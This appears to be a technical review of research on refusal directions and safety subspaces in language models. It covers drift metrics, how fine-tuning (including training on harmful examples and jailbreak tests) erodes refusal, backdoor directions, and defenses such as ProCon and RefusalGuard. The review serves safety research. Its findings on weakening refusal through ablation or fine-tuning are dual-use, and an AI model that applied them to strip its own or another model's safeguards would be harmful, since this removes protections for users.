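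Describing how two subspaces differ generally takes more than one angle. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) presents principal angles as the extension of the angle between two lines. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of unit vectors, one from each subspace. Each later angle comes from the next closest pair that is perpendicular to the vectors already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. In practice, one singular value decomposition of B_oldᵀB_new gives all the angles, because its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are their cosines.

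Asif and Amiri condense the angles into one number:

drift = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ_k)/k.

Nuclear-norm drift is named after the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The drift is 0 for identical subspaces and 1 for perpendicular ones.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* averages the squares instead. For each of two matrices, which may hold weight updates or activations, it keeps the fewest singular directions that together contain a chosen share of the matrix's energy. If these subspaces have k₁ and k₂ dimensions, then

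mode subspace overlap = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/min(k₁, k₂).

Here is a small example. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be perpendicular unit vectors. The old plane contains e₁ and e₂. The new plane contains e₁ and a vector turned 60 degrees from e₂ toward e₃, which is 0.5e₂ + 0.866e₃. Multiplying the two bases gives

B_oldᵀB_new = [1, 0; 0, 0.5],

with a semicolon separating the rows. The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The drift is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, and the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

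Whether 0.625 is a lot depends on the size of the surrounding space. The expected overlap of two random subspaces is

max(k₁, k₂)/d,

where d is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, chance is 2/3, so an overlap of 0.625 shows nothing. (Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line, which guarantees one angle of zero.) The drift is no more informative, since random planes in three dimensions have an average drift of exactly 0.25. In 4,096 dimensions, however, chance overlap is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, and chance drift is about 0.98. There, the same two planes would be strikingly similar.

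The overlap expected by chance also grows with the number of directions kept. If each subspace held 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions, two random subspaces would overlap by 0.5. The overlap is 1 whenever the smaller subspace lies wholly inside the larger one, even if the safety subspace has spread into hundreds of new directions.

An average can hide the loss of a single important direction. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compared weight updates from clean training with updates that planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model produce an attacker's text. Among the five leading directions, most angles were below 30 degrees and one was above 70. Removing that direction from the update disabled the backdoor. If four angles are 20 degrees and the fifth is 80, the drift is 0.21, the same as if all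 five were about 38 degrees. The full list of angles is therefore needed to tell a moderate turn of the whole subspace from the near-total loss of one direction.

Even the full list of principal angles does not show changes within a subspace. If the refusal direction moves from e₁ to e₂ while the plane containing both stays the same, every principal angle is zero.

### How much of an update lies in the subspace

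The energy kept after projection applies to a weight update ΔW and needs no new search:

energy kept = ‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖².

Here P = B_oldB_oldᵀ is the projection onto the old subspace, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The share expected by chance is k/d, or about 1% for 41 directions out of 4,096.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) uses this kind of comparison. In its fine-tuning attacks, the update was 2.1 to 2.5 times as concentrated along the refusal direction as along a random vector, which suggests that the overlap was not just chance. But in a 4,096-dimensional space, 2.5 times the energy expected along a random direction would be only 0.06% of the update's total, so the ratio alone doesn't establish that the part of the update along the refusal direction caused the damage.

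The share of an update's energy in the subspace also doesn't measure the absolute amount there. An update of length 10 with 1% of its energy in the subspace has a squared length of 1 there, while an update of length 1 with 50% of its energy there has only 0.5. Some papers use lengths without squaring them. Asif and Amiri estimate how the task's training signal would move a harmful prompt's activation, then divide the length of the part of that movement inside the old subspace by the movement's total length. An interference score of 10% therefore corresponds to 1% of the energy.

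All these measures give each direction in the subspace equal weight. Springer and colleagues weight directions by how sensitive the model's safe answers are to them. They flatten the update to each weight matrix into a vector, compress it with the same random projection that they used for the Fisher matrix F, and compute

overlap score = δᵀFδ,

where δ is the compressed update. Take a Fisher matrix with eigenvalues 100 and 1 and an update of 0.1 in the sensitive direction and 0.3 in the other. The score is 100 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 = 1.09. The sensitive direction has only 10% of the update's energy but contributes 92% of the score.

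Because Springer and colleagues don't divide by the size of the update, doubling an update quadruples its score. One dataset could therefore score higher than another just because training on it moved the weights further. Their theory suggests correcting for this by comparing the score with the expected score of a random update of the same length, which is ‖δ‖² times the average eigenvalue of F. Here that is 0.10 × 50.5 = 5.05, so the example update scores about a fifth of what a random update would score on average. In their experiments, the uncorrected score tracked harmfulness more clearly for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. The score also relies on the Fisher matrix of the starting model, whose sensitive directions may change during training.

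### Why an angle of 74 degrees can mean very little

In high-dimensional spaces, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, an angle of roughly 89 degrees. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026), the interventions trained to control refusal ended up far from the refusal direction, but the paper acknowledges that in a high-dimensional space this separation alone is no evidence that refusal needs more than one direction.

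The chance angle between large subspaces is harder to guess. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained LoRA updates to Google's Gemma-2-9B at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, using 10,000 Alpaca examples. Prasanth K then ran the model with and without each update, recorded the difference in the residual stream at six layers, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences for each rank and layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. The public collection Gemma Scope already has such features for the base model.

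Prasanth K took the 256 leading directions from each set of 16,384 features and computed principal angles between the LoRA and base-model subspaces. The mean angle was 73.7 degrees. About 66% of the angles were above 70 degrees and none were below 20. Prasanth K presents this as rigorous evidence that LoRA features occupy a separate subspace, and warns that safety audits built on base-model features could miss them.

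Aubrun's formula predicts that the angles between random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space, the size of Gemma's residual stream, range from about 59 to 90 degrees. The predicted mean is about 77 degrees, with about 75% of the angles above 70. The absence of angles below 20 degrees is therefore expected by chance, and the LoRA features were slightly closer to the base model's than random ones would be.

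The study also reports, as a sign of robustness, that the mean angle stayed within 2 degrees as the number of directions varied from 64 to 512. But the angle expected by chance falls from about 83 to about 71 degrees over that range, so an angle of about 74 degrees means clear overlap with 64 directions and slightly less overlap than chance with 512.

The study's cosines have a similar problem. The best match for a LoRA feature among all 16,384 base-model features had an average cosine of 0.071. The study compares this with an expected value of about zero, which is correct for a single random pair, but the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.066.

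A random baseline only gives the angle expected between unrelated subspaces. Interpreting 74 degrees also requires the angle between two autoencoders trained separately on the same base model, which could also be large. Prasanth K did not make this comparison but lists it as a priority for future work. The LoRA updates were also weak, since the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts. Fine-tuning may still create new features, but the angles don't demonstrate it.

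### Controls that a test needs

Random subspaces should have the same rank as the safety subspace, because larger subspaces capture more of any update. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* uses two kinds of random subspace. One is built from k singular vectors drawn at random from the alignment update, which tests whether the leading directions differ from the rest. The other uses k directions from a random matrix, which tests whether any k directions would give similar results.

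As with ablation, a random control is weak, here because training tends to concentrate updates in relatively few directions. In that paper, every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, even when one came from math training and the other from harmful training. The stricter control is again a subspace built the same way from data unrelated to safety.

Updates should also be equal in size, or researchers should report how rescaling the updates changes the result. The amount of training matters for the same reason. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's ordinary fine-tuning took 936 steps per task, while the runs that included safety examples took 1,032, so they also ran ordinary fine-tuning with 1,032 steps and the same batching as the safety runs. This change moved the average ASR by at most 3.3 percentage points, far less than the main differences between their methods.

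The estimated direction is also noisy. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how quickly difference-in-means directions for various behaviors stabilize as prompts are added. For most datasets, a direction from 100 pairs of prompts had a cosine above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, the cosine was above 0.95.

These figures somewhat overstate the agreement between samples, because the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs. If each pair contributes independent noise, a cosine of 0.9 between the direction from 100 pairs and the direction from all 500 implies a cosine of only about 0.76 between directions from two separate sets of 100. A researcher who used different prompts before and after training could mistake that difference for substantial drift. Using the same prompts both times cancels much of the noise, but the result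 may then hold only for those prompts. The safest approach is to extract the direction from the starting model several times with fresh prompts, and to count a change as drift only if it exceeds the variation among those extractions. Ablations should be evaluated on another separate set of prompts, as in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*.

The choice of layer can also change the conclusion. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the corrected cosine in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* averaged 0.50 across layers but reached 0.80 at the best one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used one fixed layer per model (16 in Mistral, 12 in Llama). This prevents them from picking a convenient layer at each checkpoint, but it could miss changes in other layers. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* reports drift at every layer and finds that it varies with depth.

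Two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, because the random seed affects the order of the examples and the starting values of LoRA's matrices. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated their main comparison with three seeds, though for only one order of tasks. Prasanth K used a single seed, so we can't tell whether differences of a degree or two between ranks are larger than the variation between runs.

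## Does fine-tuning move the refusal direction, and does holding it in place help?

Fine-tuning moves the refusal direction, at least in the models that researchers have tracked through a training run, and those models also answer more harmful requests as training goes on. Several methods designed to hold the direction in place preserve more of the refusal behavior than ordinary fine-tuning does. It's less clear whether they work because they prevent drift.

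### How the direction moves during a run

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* tracked the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B during LoRA training for ten epochs (passes through the data). The training data combined 6,659 step-by-step reasoning examples with 10,000 Alpaca examples. The researchers re-extracted the refusal direction at several checkpoints and computed its cosine similarity to the original at each layer.

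The cosine fell in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch and only slightly during the last five. Drift grew with depth in the two Llama models, while in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers but also strong in the late ones. The researchers suggest that the direction moves most at the start because the training loss is high then, which makes the weight updates large.

Refusal weakened in the same runs. The average ASR over six test sets rose from 6.1% to 61.2% in Llama-2, from 5.7% to 71.3% in Llama-3 and from 18.9% to 69.1% in Qwen2. Four of the six sets contain jailbreaks, and these account for most of the increase. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2's replies rose from 1.03 to 2.02 on plain requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, and from 1.01 to 4.29 on one set of templated jailbreaks.

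The study measured drift only for this benign data, but it also tested refusal after adding 100 examples of the model complying with malicious instructions. Llama-2's ASR then reached 67.1%, only about six points higher than with the benign data alone.

Asif and Amiri studied a harsher case, in which they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten synthetic harmful examples. They tried both LoRA and representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to its activations. With either method, harmful prompts activated the refusal cone less as training went on, while cone drift, task interference and ASR rose. Their most detailed figures come from a ReFT run:

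| Checkpoint | Cosine with old subspace | Length inside it, relative to start | Cone drift | Task interference | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

The starting cosine is surprisingly high. Squaring it shows that the cone's subspace holds 83% of the activation's energy, even though the cone in this analysis seems to have only four dimensions out of 4,096. The subspace therefore probably includes a large component that harmless prompts share. The figures cover only harmful prompts, so a shift common to all prompts could explain part of the decline.

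Asif and Amiri also report that activations on harmful prompts concentrated on fewer of the cone's directions. The largest direction's average share rose from 31% to 53%, while the average entropy, which measures how evenly the activation is spread, fell from 1.384 to 1.252. These figures can't all be right, because with four directions and an average largest share of 53%, the average entropy can be at most 1.21.

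In the ReFT run, drift peaked at layer 16 of 32 and was lower at layers 8 and 24. *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, by contrast, found that drift in Llama models kept growing with depth. The two studies used different training methods and measured drift differently, so their results may not conflict.

Harmful data did more damage per example than benign data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 70.5% on AdvBench after LoRA training on the ten harmful examples, and 36% after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

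### ProCon: a penalty on movement along the direction

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* tries to limit drift with a method called ProCon, short for projection constraint. Let r̂ be the refusal direction of the starting model at some layer, and let x be the activation of one token in a training answer. ProCon computes how far x extends along r̂, compares this with the value before training, and adds the difference to the loss:

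L = L_task + α × (sum over layers and answer tokens of |r̂ᵀx_now − r̂ᵀx_start|).

If a token started 4 units along the direction and is now at 4.6, it contributes 0.6 to the sum. With α = 0.1, that adds 0.06 to the loss.

ProCon's penalty applies to the training examples, which are normally benign, and not to harmful prompts. It also doesn't hold the refusal direction itself in place. In the earlier toy layer, the penalty would have been zero for the update that turned the refusal direction by 45 degrees. The researchers therefore had to measure whether the penalty reduces drift, and they found that it did in all three models, most clearly in the late layers.

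With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the models learned the reasoning task about as well as without the penalty. With α at 1 or 2, they refused more but learned less. Because drift is fastest at the start, the researchers also tried a warm-up variant that begins with the strong penalty and then switches to ordinary training. The two Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs, and Qwen2 needed about sixteen.

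Another variant adds 1,000 safety examples to the training data. The researchers reason that benign instructions all lie on one side of the refusal direction, so the penalty gives a stronger signal when the data covers both sides. The extra examples also halved the number of warm-up epochs needed.

Each cell below gives the average ASR, followed by accuracy on the reasoning task.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-2-7B with 100 harmful examples |
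|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% | 6.1% / 41.6% |
| Ordinary | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% | 67.1% / 66.6% |
| Safety data only | 35.3% / 66.8% | – | – | 46.4% / 65.0% |
| Constant penalty | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% | 56.0% / 65.6% |
| Warm-up penalty | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% | 39.8% / 66.8% |
| Constant penalty and safety data | 17.0% / 66.8% | 12.5% / 76.8% | 21.2% / 75.8% | 21.6% / 66.4% |
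| Warm-up penalty and safety data | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% | 15.2% / 66.6% |

All the penalized models scored within about one point of ordinary training on the task, but their safety gains varied much more. The constant penalty more than halved Llama-2's attack success rate (ASR) on benign data but lowered Llama-3's by less than nine points. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, so these ASR figures may overstate the harm.

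Keeping a light penalty after the warm-up made little consistent difference. With α = 0.001, ASR fell by about three points in Llama-2, rose by about three in Llama-3 and hardly changed in Qwen2. Most of the warm-up variant's benefit therefore seems to come from the early epochs.

### RefusalGuard and SAGE: limits on activation edits

Asif and Amiri's defense, RefusalGuard, builds on ReFT. At chosen layers and token positions, ReFT replaces an activation h with h + Δ(h), where

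Δ(h) = Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

R and W have only a few rows, so each edit stays within a low-dimensional subspace. RefusalGuard projects the edit onto the refusal subspace of the starting model and penalizes the squared length of that part:

L = L_task + λ × (average of ‖PΔ(h)‖², summed over layers).

Suppose an edit is (0.3, 0.4, 1.2) and the first two coordinates span the refusal subspace. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The 1.2 adds nothing because it lies outside the subspace. This penalty covers only the new edit at each layer, while ProCon's covers any movement along the refusal direction, including movement that begins in earlier layers.

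The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on the ten harmful examples. Circuit Breaker and RepBend are earlier defenses that also work on activations. The first three rows give the ASR, followed by the share of replies with the highest harmfulness ratings. DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench are additional sets of harmful requests. The last three rows give accuracy on math problems, general instructions and question answering.

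| Test | LoRA | Circuit Breaker | RepBend | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 70.5% / 67.0% | 23.0% / 34.0% | 12.0% / 28.0% | 0.9% / 21.0% |
| DirectHarm4 | 69.0% / 65.5% | 21.5% / 32.5% | 10.5% / 26.5% | 2.0% / 33.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 75.0% / 69.0% | 27.0% / 36.0% | 14.5% / 29.0% | 1.8% / 23.0% |
| GSM8K | 76.0% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 67.0% |
| OpenOrca | 82.5% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
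| ARC | 70.5% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% |

Measured by attack success rate (ASR), RefusalGuard almost eliminates the damage from fine-tuning, but its harmfulness ratings are much less favorable. On DirectHarm4, only 2% of its replies counted as successful attacks, yet a third received the highest harmfulness ratings, and RepBend did better on those ratings. It's hard to see how a model that refuses 98% of requests could produce so many replies rated this harmful, so the near-zero ASR figures deserve some suspicion until someone explains the mismatch.

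RefusalGuard also had the lowest task accuracy of the four methods, six to nine points below LoRA. The gap was only 1.7 to 2.3 points when Asif and Amiri fine-tuned the same model on benign data (GSM8K, medical questions or OpenOrca). In those runs, RefusalGuard kept ASR between 3.5% and 5.5%, compared with 33% to 39.5% for LoRA.

Neither study measured over-refusal, which is an important omission in tests of methods designed to protect refusal.

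*Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* describes Safety-Aware Gated Editing (SAGE), which uses a strict constraint instead of a penalty. SAGE freezes the model's weights and learns edits to its activations. It first estimates a refusal subspace, then makes each edit perpendicular to that subspace by replacing the proposed edit e with e − Pe, where P is the projection onto the subspace. Some edits add a vector to the activation and others rescale it, and learned gates control how strongly each one applies.

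*Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation* reports tests of SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with small amounts of training data from ARC and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. SAGE had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than standard lightweight fine-tuning on three safety benchmarks, with competitive task accuracy and no added safety examples. It also had a lower ASR than the same kind of editing without the restriction that keeps edits orthogonal to the refusal direction. This second comparison is more useful because the training method stays the same. However, the restriction applies only where the edits happen, so the refusal signal can still weaken in later layers.

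### Is drift the cause?

Drift and ASR rose together in both studies, but many things change steadily during training, so checkpoints from one run are weak evidence that drift raises ASR. The penalty experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed the training and saw less drift and less harm. But the added safety data, the change of training method or a general restraint on the updates could explain some of the reduction in harm.

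The ProCon results for Llama-2 separate the effect of the penalty from that of the safety data. On benign data, the constant penalty alone lowered ASR by 32 points, safety data alone by 26, and the two together by 44. With the 100 harmful examples, the reductions were 11, 21 and 46 points, so the combined reduction exceeded the sum of the separate ones. In both settings, using the penalty with safety data lowered ASR more than safety data alone.

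The study can't show the same for Llama-3 or Qwen2, because it has no run with safety data alone for either model. The missing run matters most for Llama-3, where the constant penalty lowered ASR by 9 points without safety data and by 59 points with it. Even a small amount of safety data can have a large effect. Guo and colleagues found that training on only ten safety examples brought ASR back to zero in models that had lost their refusals after training on 100 benign examples.

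The rival method SWAT also weakens the case for drift. It also uses a warm-up stage, but to shift learning toward parts of the model whose changes do little damage to safety, without using the refusal direction. With the same 1,000 safety examples, SWAT reached an ASR of 11.0% in Llama-3 and 20.9% in Qwen2, not far from ProCon's best results of 9.2% and 17.6%. Without those examples, SWAT's ASR in Llama-3 was 31.4%, lower than the 37.9% for ProCon's warm-up variant.

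RefusalGuard's comparison with LoRA has a different problem, because it changes the training method and adds a penalty at the same time. Asif and Amiri's ablation of λ is more informative because it uses ReFT throughout. Raising λ from 0 to 0.10 cut cone drift from 0.31 to 0.11 and ASR from 41% to 12%, while the task score fell from 78.1% to 77.2%. At λ = 0.50, ASR returned to the starting model's 7%, but the task score fell to 74.9%.

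The ablation is the best evidence that RefusalGuard's penalty itself helps, but we can't tell from it how much the penalty contributed to the drop in attack success rate in the main results, from about 70% with LoRA to about 1%. The rate in the ablation never went below 7%, so the two sets of results probably come from different setups.

A stronger penalty may also help just by making the updates smaller. General methods of restraining training can protect refusal without using a safety direction. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate reached 63.6% with full fine-tuning, 32.7% with an optimizer that favors solutions where small weight changes affect the loss less, and 4.5% with LoRA.

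ProCon's light penalty left task accuracy almost unchanged, so it did not work by stopping the model from learning. How far a model's activations move overall is also not a good guide to its safety. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while limiting how far its activations could move. Its share of harmful replies still rose from 12% to 59% over a stretch of training in which that distance hardly changed.

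Applying an equally strong penalty to a control subspace, with updates of matched size, would settle this, but neither the ProCon paper nor the RefusalGuard paper reports such a test. The ProCon paper does rule out one simpler explanation, the extra epochs that the warm-up adds, because safety got worse when ordinary training ran for the same number of epochs.

Drift could also be a symptom of weakened refusal rather than its cause. When the ProCon researchers added safety data, drift fell further, as we would expect if any training that keeps a model refusing also keeps its refusal direction steady. One way to check is to restore the original direction, as *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) did in a Llama-2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data. Fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position where the search finds the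 refusal direction, so the researchers wrote the original direction into the weights of the layer where they found the new one. The success score of GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of text to a request, fell from 31 to 4.

So the fine-tuned model still responds to the old direction. But adding a refusal direction makes even a model that was never fine-tuned refuse more, so the recovery doesn't prove that drift caused the loss.

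Experiments on individual layers suggest that an intact signal in the middle of the model isn't enough to preserve refusal. Guo and colleagues copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the lost gap between refusal and compliance scores, which is unsurprising because the next word depends almost directly on that activation. Copying from earlier layers restored less, so the fine-tuned later layers partly overrode the aligned model's signal.

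Lu and colleagues found something similar with a penalty that holds the whole activation of a few harmful prompts near its original value. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on data that was 10% harmful, and without the penalty, 67.8% of its replies to harmful prompts were harmful. Holding the activation at the final layer cut this to 5.8%, but holding it at layer 30 of 32 only cut it to 55.9%. Since holding the entire activation two layers from the end did so little, holding one direction in a middle layer is unlikely to stop deliberate training on harmful data.

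ProCon's comparison seems to favor the earlier layers. In Llama-2, the attack success rate was 28.8% when every layer was penalized and 48.3% when only the last layer was. The two results are compatible, because ProCon's last-layer penalty controls only one direction, and only on the training examples. More drift also doesn't always mean less refusal. In the replay experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the method that rotated the refusal direction further also led to fewer harmful answers.

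## Is there a safety subspace separate from general ability?

ProCon's penalty limited movement along the refusal direction, and the models still learned their new task. Defenses that filter weight updates rely on a stronger assumption, that refusal depends on a subspace of the weights that other learning mostly doesn't use. If refusal and other learning share their main directions, protecting those directions will block useful training too.

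Researchers disagree about whether language models have a safety subspace separate from general ability. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues examined five models and found no such subspace. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that using LoRA to train a model to refuse creates one.

### Keeping only the alignment directions

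Ponkshe and colleagues studied Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen-2.5. They defined the alignment subspace as the leading SVD directions of the difference between the aligned and base weights.

They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 math problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. They projected each update onto the alignment subspace and added only that projection to the aligned model. They measured math ability by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini score replies to AdvBench from 1 (least harmful) to 5. As controls, they used random subspaces of the same size.

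The alignment subspace captured no more of either update's energy than the random subspaces did, so harmful training doesn't concentrate its changes in the directions that alignment changed most. But the part of an update in the alignment subspace usually affected behavior more than the part in a random subspace. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. The random quarter comes from the same SVD, and directions from a random matrix gave nearly the same scores.

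| Model | Math, before → full update | Math, top quarter | Math, random quarter | Harm, before → full update | Harm, top quarter | Harm, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
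| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top alignment directions amplify whatever the model is learning, whether algebra or compliance with harmful requests. If so, a filter based on those directions controls how much the model changes but not whether the change is good or bad.

The symmetry between math gain and added harm holds best in the smallest models. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the top quarter produced 43% of the full update's math gain and 46% of its added harm, compared with about 20% of each for a random quarter. In Llama-2 7B, the top quarter produced 40% of the math gain and 36% of the added harm, compared with 30% and 10% for a random quarter. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the top quarter added more harm than a random one but no more math gain. The results for the larger models are therefore some evidence that the alignment directions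 matter more for harm than for math, as would be expected if those directions partly encoded safety.

These differences are too small to settle the question. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a gap of one percentage point is within sampling error, and the results have no error bars. The harm scores barely move in some models. After training on 4,000 harmful answers, Qwen-2.5 7B scored only 2.12 out of 5, and the gap between the top and random quarters was 0.12. No model had more than 7 billion parameters.

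The subspaces are also very large, with a quarter of the 4,096 directions coming to 1,024. When the researchers kept only the top 1%, or about 40 directions, Llama-2's harm score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81. The experiment shows where harmful training has its effect, which is only indirect evidence about a single refusal direction or a five-dimensional refusal cone.

Ponkshe and colleagues also built a subspace from safety training alone. They trained base models on safe answers from BeaverTails, repeated the test, and got similar results. But this training made the models only a little safer. Llama-2 7B scored 3.54 for harm after the training, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's aligned version. A subspace taken from such a model may not contain much of what makes an aligned model refuse.

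### Removing them from a contaminated update

A developer who wants to clean up an update would instead remove the directions suspected of carrying harm. To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the top alignment directions from the update. If those directions carried the harm, removing them should have lowered harm faster than math performance, but both fell together. Removing the top directions lowered math performance more than removing random ones and reduced harm at about the same rate.

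The tables for this experiment seem to report the reverse operation, keeping the top directions, because their captions describe it and the scores rise with the fraction kept. They also show little selectivity. In Llama-2 7B, the whole mixed update raised math accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. Keeping the top half of the directions gave 25% and 2.15, while keeping random halves gave 25–26% and 2.09–2.15. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the top half again leaned slightly toward harm, scoring 1.60 compared with 1.46–1.48 for random halves, with about the same math accuracy.

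Filtering weakened the math skill that the update had just taught, but in the two Qwen models where the researchers checked, it did not damage what the models already knew. Their MMLU scores stayed within about a point under every projection, and they refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts. The loss is narrower than "safety is entangled with general ability" suggests, although it still matters to a developer who fine-tunes a model to teach it something.

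Projection may have weakened all the projected updates more than the stated fractions imply. In Llama-2 7B, projecting the mixed update onto 99% of the directions removed about a quarter of the added harm, whichever directions the researchers kept. This may be because some of Llama-2's MLP matrices have 11,008 outputs but only 4,096 inputs, so SVD yields at most 4,096 output directions, and projecting onto them can discard much of an update. The comparison between top and random directions still holds.

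### Comparing updates and activations

The alignment subspace might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of the updates with each other, using mode subspace overlap. They reasoned that alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so a safety subspace should appear in both updates. (The overlap ignores signs, so it can detect a shared direction even if the two updates push along it in opposite ways.)

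The math and harmful updates typically overlapped more than the alignment and harmful updates, which were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. The update from safety training alone overlapped most with the math update. The researchers also tried safety training by direct preference optimization on Llama-3.2 1B and found the same overall pattern.

The training setup could explain part of this. The math and harmful updates came from short training runs that started from the same aligned model and used the same optimizer and learning rate. The alignment update came from the developer's much longer training of the base model. The shared setup may make the math and harmful updates similar for reasons unrelated to safety. A third short run on harmless data with no math, such as cooking questions, would show how much similarity to expect from the setup alone.

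In the last experiment, the researchers ran 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model and measured how much the main activation directions for the three sets overlapped. The directions for math and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and those for the two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with those for the math prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as evidence against a distinct safety subspace in activations.

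However, this measure can miss a direction that separates the prompts perfectly. Suppose every harmful prompt has the activation (10, 1) and every harmless prompt has (10, −1). Each group's main direction is the line through its point. The cosine between these lines is 99/101, or 0.98, so the overlap is 0.96. Yet the second number is positive for every harmful prompt and negative for every harmless one. It accounts for only 1% of the energy, but later layers could base refusal on it alone.

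Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that strongly control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute that these directions belong to a stable subspace that encodes only safety and that developers can edit without affecting anything else. The word "linearly" in their title can mislead, because a linear rule may separate harmful prompts from harmless ones very well even if no subspace is reserved for safety.

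### Do different datasets find the same safety weights?

If a safety region is a property of the model, researchers should also find the same region whichever harmful prompts they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for methods that select individual weights, neurons or parts of a LoRA update. They ran each method on ten safety datasets and divided the number of components selected for all ten by the number selected for at least one, so identical selections would give 1.

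For most combinations of method and model, the result was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell sharply when the researchers excluded components that also scored high on ordinary instructions. For a method that selects neurons in Llama-3-8B, it fell from 0.58 to 0.19. A method based on LoRA weights had the lowest result, 0.01 in Mistral-7B, even before the exclusion. The researchers also tried to test a method that selects whole layers, but they couldn't reproduce its results.

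Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. That is a fair warning to anyone planning to freeze the weights that one dataset identifies, but a ten-way overlap is a strict measure. If each dataset selected 1% of 7 billion weights at random, we would expect no weight to appear in all ten selections. With selections of that size in Llama-2 7B, one method still had an overlap of 0.18 after the exclusion. Some of this agreement may come from weights that score high on almost any text but were not excluded. Still, the result is compatible with a small stable core alongside weights that depend on the dataset.

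### The evidence for separation

Interventions provide the strongest evidence that refusal has its own mechanism. Arditi et al. removed most refusal by ablating one direction, and Wei et al. did so by pruning about 3% of the weights. General test scores hardly changed in either case. If refusal depended on the same directions as general ability, such small edits should have lowered those scores more.

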